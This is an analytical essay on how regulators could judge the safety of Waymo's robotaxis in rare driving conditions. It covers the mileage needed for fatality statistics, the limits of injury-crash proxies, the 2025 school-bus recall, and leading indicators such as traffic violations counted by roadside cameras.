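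Waymo has driven more than 240 million miles, but it doesn't list deaths separately and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. The national death rate is also only a rough comparison for city streets. It counts each death once, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if other cars are involved too. Ordinary crash rates have a similar problem. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles. A regulator who compared a fleet's crash rate with the first figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

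The requirement grows quickly for a single environment. The next table assumes that a condition such as fog makes up 1 percent of a fleet's driving, that human drivers crash at their average rate in that condition, and that the fleet has no crashes of the kind in question.

| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed in the condition | Total miles the fleet must drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.26 per 100 million miles | 240 million | 24 billion |
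| Serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | 1.4 billion |
| Any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | 80 million |

Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, driving 24 billion miles would take 120 years. More dangerous conditions require fewer miles, because the human death rate used as the benchmark is higher. If human drivers died five times as often per mile in fog, the requirement would be 4.8 billion miles, which is still far out of reach.

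Waymo changes its software too often for any one release to accumulate enough miles for a separate comparison, so it pools all releases. A regulator could therefore approve today's software based on crashes that earlier versions avoided.

### What injury crashes can add

Injury crashes are about 300 times as common as deaths, so we can use them to measure safety in environments where Waymo has driven fewer miles. One percent of Waymo's mileage is 2.7 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about ten injury crashes, and Waymo, at its average rate, would have about two.

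But if a fault tripled Waymo's injury crash rate in that one percent, its cars would have five or six injury crashes there instead of two. That would still be about half the human number, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82.1 to 81.8 percent. A regulator who checked only whether the cars were safer than people would miss the fault.

Injury crashes are also an uncertain guide to deaths. Fatal crashes are more likely than injury crashes to involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or vehicles travelling in opposite directions. Scanlon and colleagues warn that performance in minor crashes may therefore not predict performance in severe ones. For example, a maker could prevent thousands of minor collisions at traffic lights without making its car any better at detecting a person on a dark road.

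A crash count also doesn't show how much time the car had to react. In January 2026, according to NHTSA, a Waymo car struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. This is close to the crowded-street case, but it would appear in the record as one injury crash whether the car braked as early as it could or waited half a second for confirmation.

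### The stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software is designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

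Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for driving around stopped school buses but no collisions, so the fault added nothing to its crash record. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, citing media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). When Waymo announced a recall, it also said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The pedestrian figure was relevant, but it was not evidence about school buses.

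The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. Judging by Waymo's total mileage that autumn, its cars drove roughly 30 million miles in that time. Human drivers would cause less than half a death on average over that distance, so even a release several times as deadly might have caused no fatal crashes.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and said it believed they now handled school buses better than people do. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would.

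In a later case, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and took extra time to ask a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are not a demanding benchmark here either.

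NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry, opened in November 2026, covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

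Two Waymo recalls in 2026 also concerned particular driving situations. In one, the cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and NHTSA says Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy. In the other, the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways at speed, and NHTSA says Waymo restricted freeway driving in response. The published crash comparison could not have revealed the construction-zone fault because it leaves out freeways.

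### Early indicators for rare environments

To judge safety in rare environments by results, a regulator needs events that are much more common than crashes but still predict them. Minor collisions are one option. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) found that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity events. Near misses are even more common, but researchers define them in many ways. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) examined 33 basic measures, including time to collision and whether a car obeys RSS.

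Most such measures have a serious weakness when the car's own sensors supply the data. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog and passes half a metre away may record no near miss, so the fleet with the worst detector could log the fewest near misses.

A better approach would be to count traffic violations, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its extended stop arms, so an inspector could count violations by Waymo's cars and by human drivers in the same way. Every encounter would provide evidence. If human drivers illegally passed a hypothetical 2 percent of stopped buses, 150 encounters without a violation by Waymo's cars would show with 95% confidence that they were no worse.

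Inspectors could do something similar in fog, using a roadside camera and a visibility meter to count the cars driving too fast to stop within the visible distance. This would cover every passing car without relying on the cars' own sensors, but it would miss a car that drove slowly enough and still failed to recognise what was ahead.

Researchers would then have to show that these indicators predict injuries. They could start with environments where crashes are fairly common. There they could measure an indicator for six months, on each type of road and at each time of day, and check whether it predicted injury crashes over the next six months. They should also leave out one environment, such as rain at night, and try to predict its crashes from the others. An indicator that failed this test would be little use in environments with too few crashes to check it.

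One company probably has too few crashes for such a study. Waymo's published rates imply about 183 injury crashes. Split evenly among 20 environments, that is about nine each, and chance alone would typically move each count up or down by a third. Researchers would need data from several companies, with mileage for each environment. The UN rules will make manufacturers report safety-relevant events, but researchers can't calculate rates from event counts without the mileage.

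A maker could also improve its score without making its cars safer. If a regulator counted every hard stop as a near miss, for example, the maker could lower its count by having its cars wait longer before braking. To detect that, the regulator would need to see how the maker had set the trade-off, as Cooper and Levy proposed.
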